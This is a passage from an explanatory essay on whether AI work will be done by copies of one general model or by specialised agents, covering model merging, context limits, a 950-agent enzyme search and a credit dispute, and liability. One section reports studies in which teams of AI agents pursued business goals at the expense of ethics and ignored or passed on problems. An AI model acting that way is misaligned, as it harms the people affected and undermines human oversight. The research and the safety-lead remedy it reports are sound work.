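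Drexler started from the same premise, that people pass on knowledge by teaching while AI systems can download it. But he used it to argue that developers would train agents centrally and then distribute them, and he still expected different services to run on different systems.

Although a whole model is easy to copy, there is no easy way to combine what two models have learned. Ma and colleagues found that averaging the weights of specialist models loses most of their gains. Distillation requires another round of training. An AI that learns contract law cannot yet copy that skill alone to another model.

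A further objection is that context is finite. Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees who each write 5,000 tokens of messages and notes in an eight-hour day, for a total of 50 million tokens. A model with a context window of one million tokens could hold about ten minutes' worth of this text. Different copies would have to follow different parts of the business, and they would soon have different information.

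Defenders of the single-AI view reply that a copy rarely needs the full record and can pass on a summary instead. They add that most jobs may need little local knowledge, since people usually become competent at a new one within three years, and that a sufficiently capable model could hold the contexts of many jobs and switch between them. A summary could plausibly be enough for a stable job such as checking invoices. It is less likely to be enough where a detail becomes important only later, because whoever wrote the summary had no reason to keep it. The outcome depends on whether relevant context grows faster than the models' capacity to hold it, which no one has measured.

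Copies of a model could diverge further if they kept learning after release. Today's copies stay alike because their weights don't change while they work. If a hospital's copy learned from its patients and a law firm's copy learned from its cases, their weights would differ within weeks. Developers would want to merge what the copies had learned, just as makers of self-driving cars want to pool their records. But merging can lose some of what each copy learned, and the hospital and the law firm may both refuse to allow it.

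### A search with 950 agents

Copies of one model can divide work even when they have identical skills. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. The agents worked for about 20,000 hours in total, which would have taken a single agent more than two years. Dividing work this way saves time, but it isn't a reason to train models with different weights.

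The discovery led to a dispute over credit. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The enzymes' function was still unknown in early October.

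If Anthropic's account is right, the Claude that talked to the Copenhagen team had information that the 950 agents lacked. No technical limit prevented the company from training on the conversations. It had chosen not to, and users who share unpublished results depend on that choice. This limits the argument that AI can share everything it learns, because some people don't want it to.

### Roles within a team

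Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single AI agents with teams of agents on 12 tasks set in a consultancy and a software company. The teams did better at the business goal but worse on ethics. In an example about loan profits from *Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation* (2026), the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35, on scales from 0 to 1.

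*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) traced much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less than agents working alone, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Teams became safer when one agent was named safety lead, or when a coordinating agent published a safety specification.

This matters for Drexler's plan to have AI systems criticise each other, because telling every agent to criticise the rest may not be enough. A critic may need to be told that finding faults is its own job. Naming a safety lead takes one line of instructions and no new training. The team then has a specialist, but the specialisation is in the system around the model.

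Some teams combine different agents rather than copies of one. Anita Srinivasan (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a main agent splits a request into parts and passes them to specialised agents, often built by different companies. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers the possibility that many limited agents working together will have general ability before any single agent does. This is close to Drexler's forecast, although the agents could all run on general models and be limited only by their tools and permissions. Such a system would also make Ngo's worry more pressing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists emergent agency, in which a group begins to act like an agent in its own right, among the sources of risk from multi-agent systems.

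### What could keep copies different

Cheaper computing would weaken some of the reasons for dividing work. One copy could follow more of a firm's business if it had more memory, and faster hardware could let one agent do a search that now takes hundreds of agents.

Variety among agents may be worth keeping. According to Live in the Future, team composition mattered more than team size in Anthropic's experiment with nine research agents. Copies of a model that all start with the same idea are likely to explore the same dead ends, and giving them different starting instructions is an easy way to prevent this.

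Legal liability also gives companies a reason to keep their agents' records and permissions separate, even when the agents run on the same model. If one company's agent gives another's a wrong figure, a court has to know which of them made the mistake. Srinivasan argues that the liability rules now being drawn up assume a single agent and don't fit chains of agents from several companies.

Conflicts of interest between people may be the most lasting reason to keep agents separate. Suppose a landlord and a tenant negotiate a lease, each using an assistant that runs on the same general model. One assistant has been told the lowest rent the landlord would accept, and the other the highest rent the tenant could pay. Neither client would want the assistants to share this information, however easy sharing became. The assistants would have to remain separate agents with separate memories and opposed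 goals. But both would be doing the same kind of work, so keeping them separate would not require specialised weights.
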